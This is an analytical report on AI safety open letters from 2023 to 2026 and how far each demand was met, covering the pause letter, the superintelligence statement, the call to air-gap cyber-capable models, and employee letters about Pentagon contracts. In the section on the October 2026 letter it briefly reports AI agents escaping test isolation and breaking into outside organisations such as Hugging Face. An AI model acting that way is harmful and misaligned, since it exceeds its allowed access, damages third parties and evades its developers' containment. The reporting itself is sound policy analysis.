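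Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that some of the researchers whose work the letter cited had rejected it, and that critics accused the Institute of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of more immediate concerns. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called the letter "virtue signaling" that damaged its organisers' credibility with developers. These are objections to the demand or to the people making it, and don't affect whether anyone met it.

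### What the labs and governments did

Google did not pause. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause in the week the letter came out. At its developer conference in May, Google (2023) announced that Gemini, its "next-generation foundation model", was "still in training" and already showed abilities that earlier models lacked. Nobody outside the company could have proved that month that Gemini would be more powerful than GPT-4, but Google presumably intended it to be. This is the clearest evidence that a major lab ignored the demand.

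Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that a draft of the letter had wrongly claimed the company was training GPT-5: "We are not and won't for some time." In May, according to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he told a US Senate subcommittee under oath that OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to start in the next six months. A commenter there noted that on 13 November, three days before those six months ran out, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. The pause requested in the letter would have ended seven weeks earlier, and working on a model may not include training it.

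If Altman's testimony was accurate, OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked, at least for its next flagship model. That would not amount to compliance, because he never presented it as a response to the letter and seemed to be describing a schedule OpenAI already had. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported that he also said the company was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" with safety issues of their own. His wording leaves room for training a stronger model under another name. Still, his testimony was the closest any lab came to a verifiable statement in those months, because he gave it under oath and lying to Congress is a crime.

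Other events that journalists held against the letter are less relevant to it. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to "a firing gun", and its examples include Amazon's decision that September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The deal shows that the industry was not slowing down, but it did not conflict with the signatories' request that labs stop training certain models.

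No government imposed a moratorium. By September the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings, according to the Future of Life Institute. The White House also got technology companies to make voluntary safety commitments, which Aguirre told Axios were "not nearly up to the task". Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety for November. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent signatory, said of those six months, "No new laws have passed." That overlooks China, where, as Aguirre pointed out, chatbots needed official approval before release, though the letter had asked for a pause in training.

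| Demand | Who had to act | When | Position on 22 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training above GPT-4 | All AI labs | At once, for at least six months | Not met: Google was training Gemini in May |
| Make the pause public and verifiable | All key actors | During the pause | Not met: no lab announced a pause |
| Impose a moratorium | Governments | If labs did not pause quickly | Not met |
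| Write shared, audited safety protocols | Labs and outside experts | During the pause | At most partly met, through voluntary commitments in the US |
| Build new rules and institutions | AI developers and policymakers | No date | Draft law in the EU, hearings in the US |

### Why the letter can hardly take the credit

Since 2023, governments have acted on some of the requests in the last row. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly meets the requests for tracking and watermarking. It requires developers to notify regulators of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. In the United States, President Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the request for tracking arguably remains unmet there.

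None of this shows that the letter worked. The EU's law was already in draft when the letter appeared. In the Senate hearing, when Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, Altman answered, "We've been calling for this", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about a new oversight agency, although IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, resisted one. So the head of one of the companies addressed publicly supported one of the letter's seven requests, and claimed to have done so for some time. The signatories had collected ideas that other people were already promoting, which made sense for a petition but makes it very hard to tell which advocate succeeded.

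ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation for almost everything that followed the letter. Hundreds of millions of people heard about it within months of its release in November 2022, and GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter. Politicians would have held hearings in 2023 anyway. Tegmark told Albergotti that the letter had made politicians comfortable asking questions, and Axios agreed that it "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". That is plausible, but the opinion polls that the Institute cited as evidence of public concern have the same problem as the Elsevier audit. They include no comparison showing what people would have thought without the letter.

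Asked whether the companies had slowed down at all, Reiner believed that they had, but conceded that "it's impossible to know". A researcher could learn a little more by searching the records of the EU negotiations and the US hearings for lawmakers who cited the letter as their reason for proposing a clause, and checking whether that clause had been in earlier drafts. Without such evidence, one can say only that the letter probably increased press coverage of AI risk for some months, which was not one of its demands.

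### Musk, xAI and the charge of hypocrisy

Musk's company X.AI, later known as xAI, was founded on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* took the date from a Nevada business filing that listed him as director. It also repeated an Insider report that he had bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned. Verdict, a technology news site, wrote that his actions "appear to contradict his public stance".

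In April 2025, OpenAI made the accusation in court, in counterclaims against Musk and xAI that responded to his lawsuit over its turn towards profit (OpenAI, 2025). The company alleged that he had "quietly created" a competitor and then backed the moratorium "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up", according to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to 'take down' AI rival*. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed his new company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. That article dates the signing to shortly before xAI was founded, but the Nevada filing shows that the company came first.

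The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the defence argued Musk sued too late, because he had known about and supported the plans for a for-profit arm. The verdict therefore does not settle why he signed the pause letter.

Musk was right that the letter, unlike his 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, did not bind him, so critics who call him a hypocrite cannot accuse him of breaking a promise. They usually argue that he did not really want the pause he asked for.

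### Wanting a rule without stopping alone

The charge of hypocrisy has a good general reply. A woman who thinks income tax should rise by two percentage points, and votes accordingly, isn't a hypocrite for paying only what she currently owes. She wants the hospitals that everyone's extra two points would build, and her contribution alone would make no noticeable difference. If the law passes and she pays without complaint, she has been consistent.

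A pause has the same structure. The signatories wanted time for safety research and regulation to catch up, and one lab stopping alone would have gained them very little, especially if rivals simply took its place. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies do not trust one another to stop. The letter's demand that the pause "include all key actors" suggests that its drafters understood this. So a person can run a lab, keep training models, and sincerely want someone to make every lab stop at once.

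But the taxpayer is sympathetic because the tax she favours would fall on her too. The pause would have applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, and X.AI, which was two weeks old, can hardly have had anything close to that. Musk could have gone on buying processors, hiring engineers and training models up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI waited. He resembles a shop owner campaigning for a tax that only larger shops would pay. The tax might be a good idea, since the larger shops may do most of the harm, but the owner can't defend himself by saying that he is willing to pay his share.

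The filing date shows that Musk had an interest in a delay, which makes OpenAI's allegation more credible but doesn't prove it. OpenAI was suing him and had every reason to interpret the dates in the worst way. Musk had also been signing warnings about AI since 2015, long before he had a lab that could benefit from a delay. His motives remain unknown, because someone who sincerely feared models larger than GPT-4 and also wanted to own one of the companies building them would have behaved the same way in March 2023.

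The reply is also weaker when a signatory runs a lab. A taxpayer can only vote on everyone's taxes, but the head of a lab is one of the few people who could together bring about a pause. He can announce that he will stop if named competitors do, or let outsiders inspect his training runs, without having to stop alone. If he does neither, the claim that he was only waiting for a general rule becomes harder to believe. No public report from those months describes Musk making such an offer on behalf of X.AI.

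A lab chief's obligation after signing depends on whether the signatories were asking each lab to pause or all labs to pause together. "Immediately" suggests the first reading, and "include all key actors" suggests the second. On the first reading, he was asking himself to do something he could do that afternoon, so continuing to train would be inconsistent with signing. The second reading fits the text better. It allows him to wait for the others before he stops training, but he should still work towards an agreement.

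A track record should therefore judge someone like Musk as the head of a lab the letter addressed, by what that lab did. X.AI probably complied, because there is no sign that it trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 before 22 September 2023. It deserves no credit for this, since it almost certainly could not have trained such a model by then. Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had refused to commit to a pause, did not comply. Judged by conduct alone, Musk comes out ahead of Pichai, but we can learn little from compliance when only some of the labs were able to disobey.

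The fairest complaint against Musk is about disclosure. The Institute listed him as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter". It listed Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who also ran AI companies, as the chief executives of Stability AI and Conjecture, so readers could allow for their interests. Readers could not do this for Musk, because almost nobody knew that his AI company, X.AI, existed. Musk answered in court that the letter was not binding, which did not address the complaint. Readers of a petition want to know who stands to gain from it even if it binds no one. Organisers could find out by asking on the sign-up form whether signatories own or run a company that the letter addresses.

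## The 2025 superintelligence statement and the 2026 letter on isolating AI models

On 22 October 2025, two and a half years after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter petition that asked for much more. In one sentence, the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last at least until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

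A year later, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, more than 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a far more specific letter. They asked organisations to keep AI models that can carry out cyberattacks cut off from outside networks by default. They also asked for an international standards body and public reporting whenever a model escapes isolation.

### Who signed the statement

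More than 800 people had signed the statement by the night before its launch, according to People Matters, which cited NBC News. By the end of that month the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000. In the summer of 2026, the Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures, but the statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected for the same petition. The Institute does not appear to have explained the difference.

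*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) is the organisers' launch release under a later date. It names the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the first signatories. It also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

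Nobody seems to have published the share of signatories who are AI researchers. The share is probably small, since the organisers were collecting names from the general public. The Institute says it confirms each signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each one. The total therefore measures popular support much better than expert opinion.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign the 2025 superintelligence statement, though one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, did, according to *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, an article from the newsletter The Rundown AI reposted by Stephen's Lighthouse. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction risk, and Elon Musk of xAI had signed the pause letter.

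Their absence is weak evidence of what they want. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because it would happen even without him. That doesn't explain why he didn't sign, since a prohibition would stop his rivals too. But an executive could sincerely want limits on everyone and still reject this text because he thinks its conditions would never be met.

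### No addressee, no date and no judge

Journalists disagreed about whom the signatories were addressing. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, took the statement as a call on the leading labs to halt their pursuit of superintelligence. The Rundown AI read it as a demand that governments prohibit that pursuit. The Rundown's reading is better, because only a government can prohibit other people's work. But the statement does not say which of the world's nearly two hundred governments should act.

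The line between permitted and prohibited AI is just as unclear. The note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks", but Hardin's release defines it as outperforming them "at most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at two thirds of such tasks would be superintelligent under the release's definition but not the note's. Developers also learn much of what a model can do only after training it, so a law would need a limit they could measure before training.

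The 2025 superintelligence statement sets no deadline for the prohibition it demands. Unlike most undated demands, this one could fail, because someone might build superintelligence while no prohibition was in force. If the signatories are right about the danger, the failure would become clear only once the danger already existed.

Someone would have to decide whether each of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition had been met. The scientific condition is stricter than it may look, because the signatories want a consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely. A scientist who thinks a safe method exists might still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. It is also unclear how much disagreement a "broad" consensus allows. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who in the same month called today's language models overrated and a technological dead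 end, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The three disagree about how serious the danger is, so they are unlikely to agree on when it has passed.

Public buy-in is easier to measure, but the signatories do not specify which public or what percentage. In a poll of Americans that the Institute released alongside the statement, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, since the other 95% presumably include people who want light regulation or have no opinion. In a second poll, of 1,004 likely voters, which *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reported in March 2026, 69% wanted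 superintelligence prohibited, again with a condition attached. Campaigners published both polls, and both covered only one country.

The words "not lifted before" also set only a minimum. A government could keep the prohibition without contradicting the statement even after both conditions had been met. Someone who wants superintelligence banned for good and someone who wants a three-year delay can therefore both sign it.

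### Whether a short text is an empty one

Critics can argue that a demand with no addressee, date or measurable limit doesn't require anyone to do anything. The best evidence for this is that the statement's own supporters describe it differently. Tegmark said at the launch that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and merely a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Russell's description fits the safety condition but not the public acceptance condition, which would keep even a system that every scientist trusted prohibited until the public accepted it. A legislator who wanted to do what the signatories asked would have to choose between these accounts.

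The organisers kept the statement short for a different reason. Their note says that the "succinct statement" is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had used almost the same words in 2023. A view becomes common knowledge only when the people who hold it also know that the others do. A senator who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of sounding like a crank, but that fear is less reasonable once a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has signed.

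A longer text would have made such a list much harder to assemble. Bannon and Rice could agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet, but they would probably not have agreed on a regulator, a budget or a treaty with China. The 2023 pause letter was more precise, giving a threshold and a minimum period, but The Decoder judged that it had no impact on the industry's pace.

The organisers' defence is good, but it changes what the statement should be credited with. The statement served as evidence of who opposed the race in October 2025 as soon as it came out, because this required only signatures. As a demand, it depended on someone else to decide what a prohibition would consist of.

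### What a prohibition would involve

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a paper that cites the statement and describes what such a prohibition "could look like in practice". The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. They would then bring in other countries, for example by offering access to AI infrastructure or threatening sanctions.

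The agreement would replace the word "superintelligence" with an amount of computing. It counts the floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need the coalition's approval and would train under its monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, they could train freely.

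These limits are so strict that they would forbid training new models at the scale of some existing ones, none of which is considered superintelligent. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. For the second reason, they would also restrict some research on algorithms. People could still use existing models.

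Inspectors could check all this because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make. The coalition would locate the existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check whether each large group of chips was running an existing model or training a new one. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

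Scher and colleagues also explain why it matters which government acts. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped without making others comply. A law in a single country would therefore technically meet the 2025 demand but do little to prevent superintelligence.

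They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up some benefits of better AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse. They expect it could last for decades and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

These details make the demand far easier to check, but some people who signed the short version would surely not sign this one. Bannon, for example, is very unlikely to endorse a council on which the United States and China jointly decide who may train AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* takes a middle course by ruling out particular designs, such as systems that can replicate themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. An evaluator could test a model for some of these abilities without first deciding whether it was superintelligent.

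Governments are far from adopting a prohibition. The Trump administration opposes any binding rules that might hinder innovation, and no US federal law specifically governs the most advanced models, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*. The administration has promoted voluntary commitments instead. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that has no enforcement mechanism. Australia plans AI legislation for 2027, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, but it would write national standards into law rather than ban anything.

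A rival petition did include a deadline. Jackson (2025) reported in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that in September 2025 more than 200 scientists and politicians called on governments to agree international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, such as a rule against letting it launch nuclear weapons. Hinton and Bengio signed this petition too. The American government opposes binding rules, so the demand will almost certainly fail, but the deadline means that anyone can check whether it has.

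### The October 2026 letter

David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that worries about models breaking out of isolation during tests had directly prompted the October 2026 letter, according to the Russian news report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter when it came out. dpa-AFX soon counted 463, and by 19 October the list had 499 names, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

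Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Toby Walsh signed again. Walsh had organised the 2018 boycott of KAIST, but this time neither he nor the others threatened to withhold anything.

They made three requests, which dpa-AFX quotes in full. Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt strong containment and "initially default to air gapping", which means disconnecting the models from outside networks, including the internet. An international body should write standards for giving such models internet access more safely and keep a record of containment failures. Security incidents of this kind "must be reported to the body and eventually made public".

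| Demand | Who must act | By when | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence (2025) | Not stated | No date | Whether a law exists |
| Agree international red lines (2025) | Governments | End of 2026 | Whether an agreement exists |
| Air-gap cyber-capable models by default (2026) | Organisations that develop, deploy or test them | Immediately | A failure, if a model attacks someone outside |
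| Set up an international standards body (2026) | Not stated | No date | Whether the body exists |
| Report containment failures and publish them (2026) | Not stated, but presumably the organisations where they happen | "Eventually", for publication | What the record contains, but not what a company left out |

The request for air gapping is the most specific, since it asks named kinds of organisation to do a definite thing now. InfoCom explains "cyber-capable" as able to find and exploit weaknesses in software, but many models can do that to some degree, so each company can still decide that its own does not qualify. NDTV reported that the letter was about models "during testing", but it also covers organisations that deploy them. The difference matters because a company can test a model on a sealed network but cannot easily sell a disconnected one to customers who want it to search the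 web. The signatories evidently expected some models to stay online, because they add that developers should limit what connected models may do, given how poorly anyone can predict what those models will do.

The word "default" also permits exceptions. A company that connected a model to the internet for half its tests could still call isolation its default.

Outsiders cannot see whether a machine in someone else's data centre has a network connection, but they can sometimes see the effects of one. If a model under test breaks into another company over the internet, it was not air-gapped, regardless of the developer's policy. A year without such attacks would be much weaker evidence that models were isolated, because a badly isolated model may not have attacked anything, or nobody may have noticed. InfoCom reports that Anthropic found three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs,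 and that two of the affected companies learned of them from Anthropic.

That history is the best argument for compulsory reporting. The public knows about most of these incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. Some come to light in other ways. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reported that a San Francisco monitoring lab found that an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. Still, unless someone had the power to inspect companies' logs, a public record of failures would be only as complete as the companies were willing to make it. Walsh compared the proposal to the independent investigation of air accidents, though a crashed aircraft is harder to hide than an AI failure.

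By contrast, anyone will be able to see whether the international body that the signatories requested exists, but they did not say who should create it. They wrote that this should happen "in consultation with governments", which suggests that somebody other than governments would take the lead. If no body exists in 2030, no particular government will have failed to do what the signatories asked.

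### Responses to the letter

By December 2026 no company was publicly known to have adopted air gapping because of the letter, and no government had announced the body the letter asked for. Several reports presented official statements as though they were replies to the letter. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to manage the risk from uncontrolled AI. Her statement concerns the need for new rules and does not address whether companies should disconnect their models. TVN24 also reported that the Trump administration had lifted a block on giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to American models for safety tests. This may make testing more independent, but it was not one of the letter's three requests.

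Canada has come closest to the proposed body. In September, before the letter appeared, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models. If the board is set up, the signatories can't claim to have thought of it first, though they can say they wanted something similar. To match their proposal, the board would also need to record containment failures.

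LeCun did not sign. He said the incidents were engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat. The signatories partly agree with him. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, they called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better containment could have prevented. If LeCun is right about the cause, there is less reason for alarm, but his argument hardly weakens the case for disconnecting the machines, since that is the sort of fix an engineer would choose.

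Companies also have their own reasons to isolate their models after a summer of embarrassing disclosures. A company that announced an air gap in 2027 would have met the request, but its lawyers and insurers might have influenced the decision more than the 499 scientists did. Crediting the letter would require knowing what the company was planning before October 2026.

### What a specific demand adds, and to whose record

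The 2026 letter's demand is specific enough that journalists and legislators can ask OpenAI or Google whether it air-gaps cyber-capable models by default, and the company has to say yes, say no, or visibly avoid answering. The superintelligence statement doesn't lead to a comparable question, because a company asked whether it is developing superintelligence can correctly reply that this depends on the definition.

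Suppose that in 2027 a company tests such a model on a machine with an open internet connection, and the model breaks into a hospital's network. Critics could cite the sentence the company had disregarded. As with the pause letter, the failure would be part of the company's track record, but the company would not have broken a promise.

The three requests may also apply to some of the signatories, because universities test AI models for hacking ability too. A professor who signed in October and ran such a test online in November would be ignoring her own advice, but she would not be breaking a promise, because the requests don't include one. The signatories could have promised to air-gap their own experiments. Most of the 499 could have kept that promise with very little effort, and an auditor could have asked each of them whether they had.

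## Letters from AI company employees in 2026

Employees of AI companies signed three prominent open letters in 2026. In February, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their employers to keep two limits on military use. In April, Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. In July, staff from several rival companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. University researchers who write to AI companies can seldom do more than ask, whereas employees could also stop working. None of the three letters includes a promise to withhold work.

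### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Staff at Google and OpenAI feared their own companies would agree to what Anthropic had turned down. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they called on the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together". They wanted the leaders to keep refusing permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

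The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing Google and OpenAI off against each other. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes them as writing that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". So the letter was partly meant to tell each company that the other's staff objected too.

By Thursday evening more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed. Engadget soon counted over 450, and the total eventually reached about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Axios described the signatories as rank-and-file workers and compared their number with the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group,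 verified that each signatory currently worked at one of the two companies. They let people hide their names, and about half of the first 450 did.

Nobody can check whether anonymous signers keep a pledge, but anonymity does less harm to a petition of this kind. A Google executive trying to judge whether OpenAI will give in needs to know how many of OpenAI's staff object, but not who they are, as long as the executive trusts the organisers' checks.

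On the Friday of the deadline, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. Altman had approached the Pentagon a day after it issued its ultimatum to Anthropic, and the two sides had a framework within 24 hours, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. About half of the letter's signatures seem to have arrived after OpenAI had decided.

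The companies did not stand together. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did argue that the Pentagon should not treat Anthropic as a security risk and should offer it the same terms as OpenAI.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI held the two limits. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI claimed that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal and described three red lines, two of which match the letter's. It would run its models only in the cloud, behind its own safety software, and keep them off devices in the field that could serve as autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the lines. But the contract also allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", which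 is close to the wording Anthropic had tried to avoid.

By the following Monday OpenAI had changed the contract. The new language rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" may leave a loophole, but the change meets much of the letter's demand on surveillance. *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* (Gold, 2026) pointed out that the language Altman posted did not mention autonomous weapons. The next day, according to a source at a staff meeting, Altman said that OpenAI could not weigh in on individual military operations.

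The letter deserves little credit for the changes. Over that weekend there were damaging leaks, and some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and moved to Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI researchers were also complaining under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin wrote that he did not think the deal "was worth it", and Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, asked for independent legal counsel to analyse the new wording. Neither had promised to leave, and both were still at OpenAI in July, when they signed the letter to the US government.

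Some employees of the two companies did act themselves in March, when they signed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. They signed in a personal capacity, according to Fortune. They took a small risk with their employers by signing, and unlike a promise, it left nothing to carry out later.

### The letter to Sundar Pichai

On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to reject a contract that would put Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks. They argued that Google could not monitor its models there, so the only way to guarantee that it was not involved in harmful uses was to "reject any classified workloads".

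Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) attributed its description of the signatories to the organisers, Google employees who did not give their names, so outsiders could not check the count themselves. About a third of the signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed, along with senior researchers at Google DeepMind.

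Google's managers and the signatories disagreed about whether contractual limits could substitute for refusing the work. According to the organisers, Google had proposed terms that would keep Gemini out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported the employees' reply that such terms could not be enforced, because Pentagon policy forbids outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in the UK who signed by name, told Bloomberg that the company had mainly responded to such worries by encouraging staff to trust its leaders to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she said.

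This letter makes the clearest demand of the three. It asked one man to turn down one kind of work, and although it set no deadline, the negotiations effectively did. He did not turn the work down, and Google had signed by the end of the month. The day after the letter, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff in a memo that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days", according to Value The Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*.

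*Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports the signatories' view that, because they work so closely with AI, they have a responsibility to "highlight and prevent" the worst uses of it. This comes close to a commitment about their own conduct, but it asserts a duty without promising to carry it out. Writing a letter is enough to highlight a danger, but preventing it usually takes more, and the signatories did not say what they would do if Pichai refused. A signatory who kept improving Gemini in May therefore broke no promise, though she would have needed to explain how that work fit the responsibility she had claimed.

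The organisers took their inspiration from the successful 2018 campaign against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition, and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract expire in March 2019. It also published principles on weapons, but dropped those principles in 2025.

Nobody can separate the effect of the Maven resignations from that of the 4,000 signatures, so the lack of a resignation threat with the 2026 letter may not explain the different outcome. Maven was also much cheaper to give up. The Next Web puts that contract at a few million dollars and the market for classified AI in 2026 at tens of billions. Google had also seen from Anthropic's case how the Pentagon treated companies that refused.

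### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", is addressed instead to the US government. Its signatories ask the government to "support an international effort" to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of increasingly automated AI development. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. The full text appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's enthusiastic blog post, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

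Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed on launch day that the signatories are not asking anyone to slow down now. The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the break-in had caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies.

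akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a plain-text copy of the public list, lists 1,134 people on launch day, 28 July. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The software developer Simon Willison reported a total of 1,324 by 2 August. In the launch-day copy, 267 people, just under a quarter, were anonymous, and a few of the other 867 would also be hard to trace. One OpenAI employee appears as "Roon", an online pseudonym. Roon says he signed with his real name and the organisers thought the pseudonym "cooler", so they evidently knew who he was.

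By the evening of the first day, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz reprints. The percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Google DeepMind figure is uncertain because the Google signatories include people from other divisions, such as a security officer at Google Cloud.

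The signatories are far more senior than those on either of the earlier lists. Amodei signed with several of his co-founders, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. The term "employee letter" is therefore slightly misleading, because one of the companies with the most at stake influenced what its staff were asking for.

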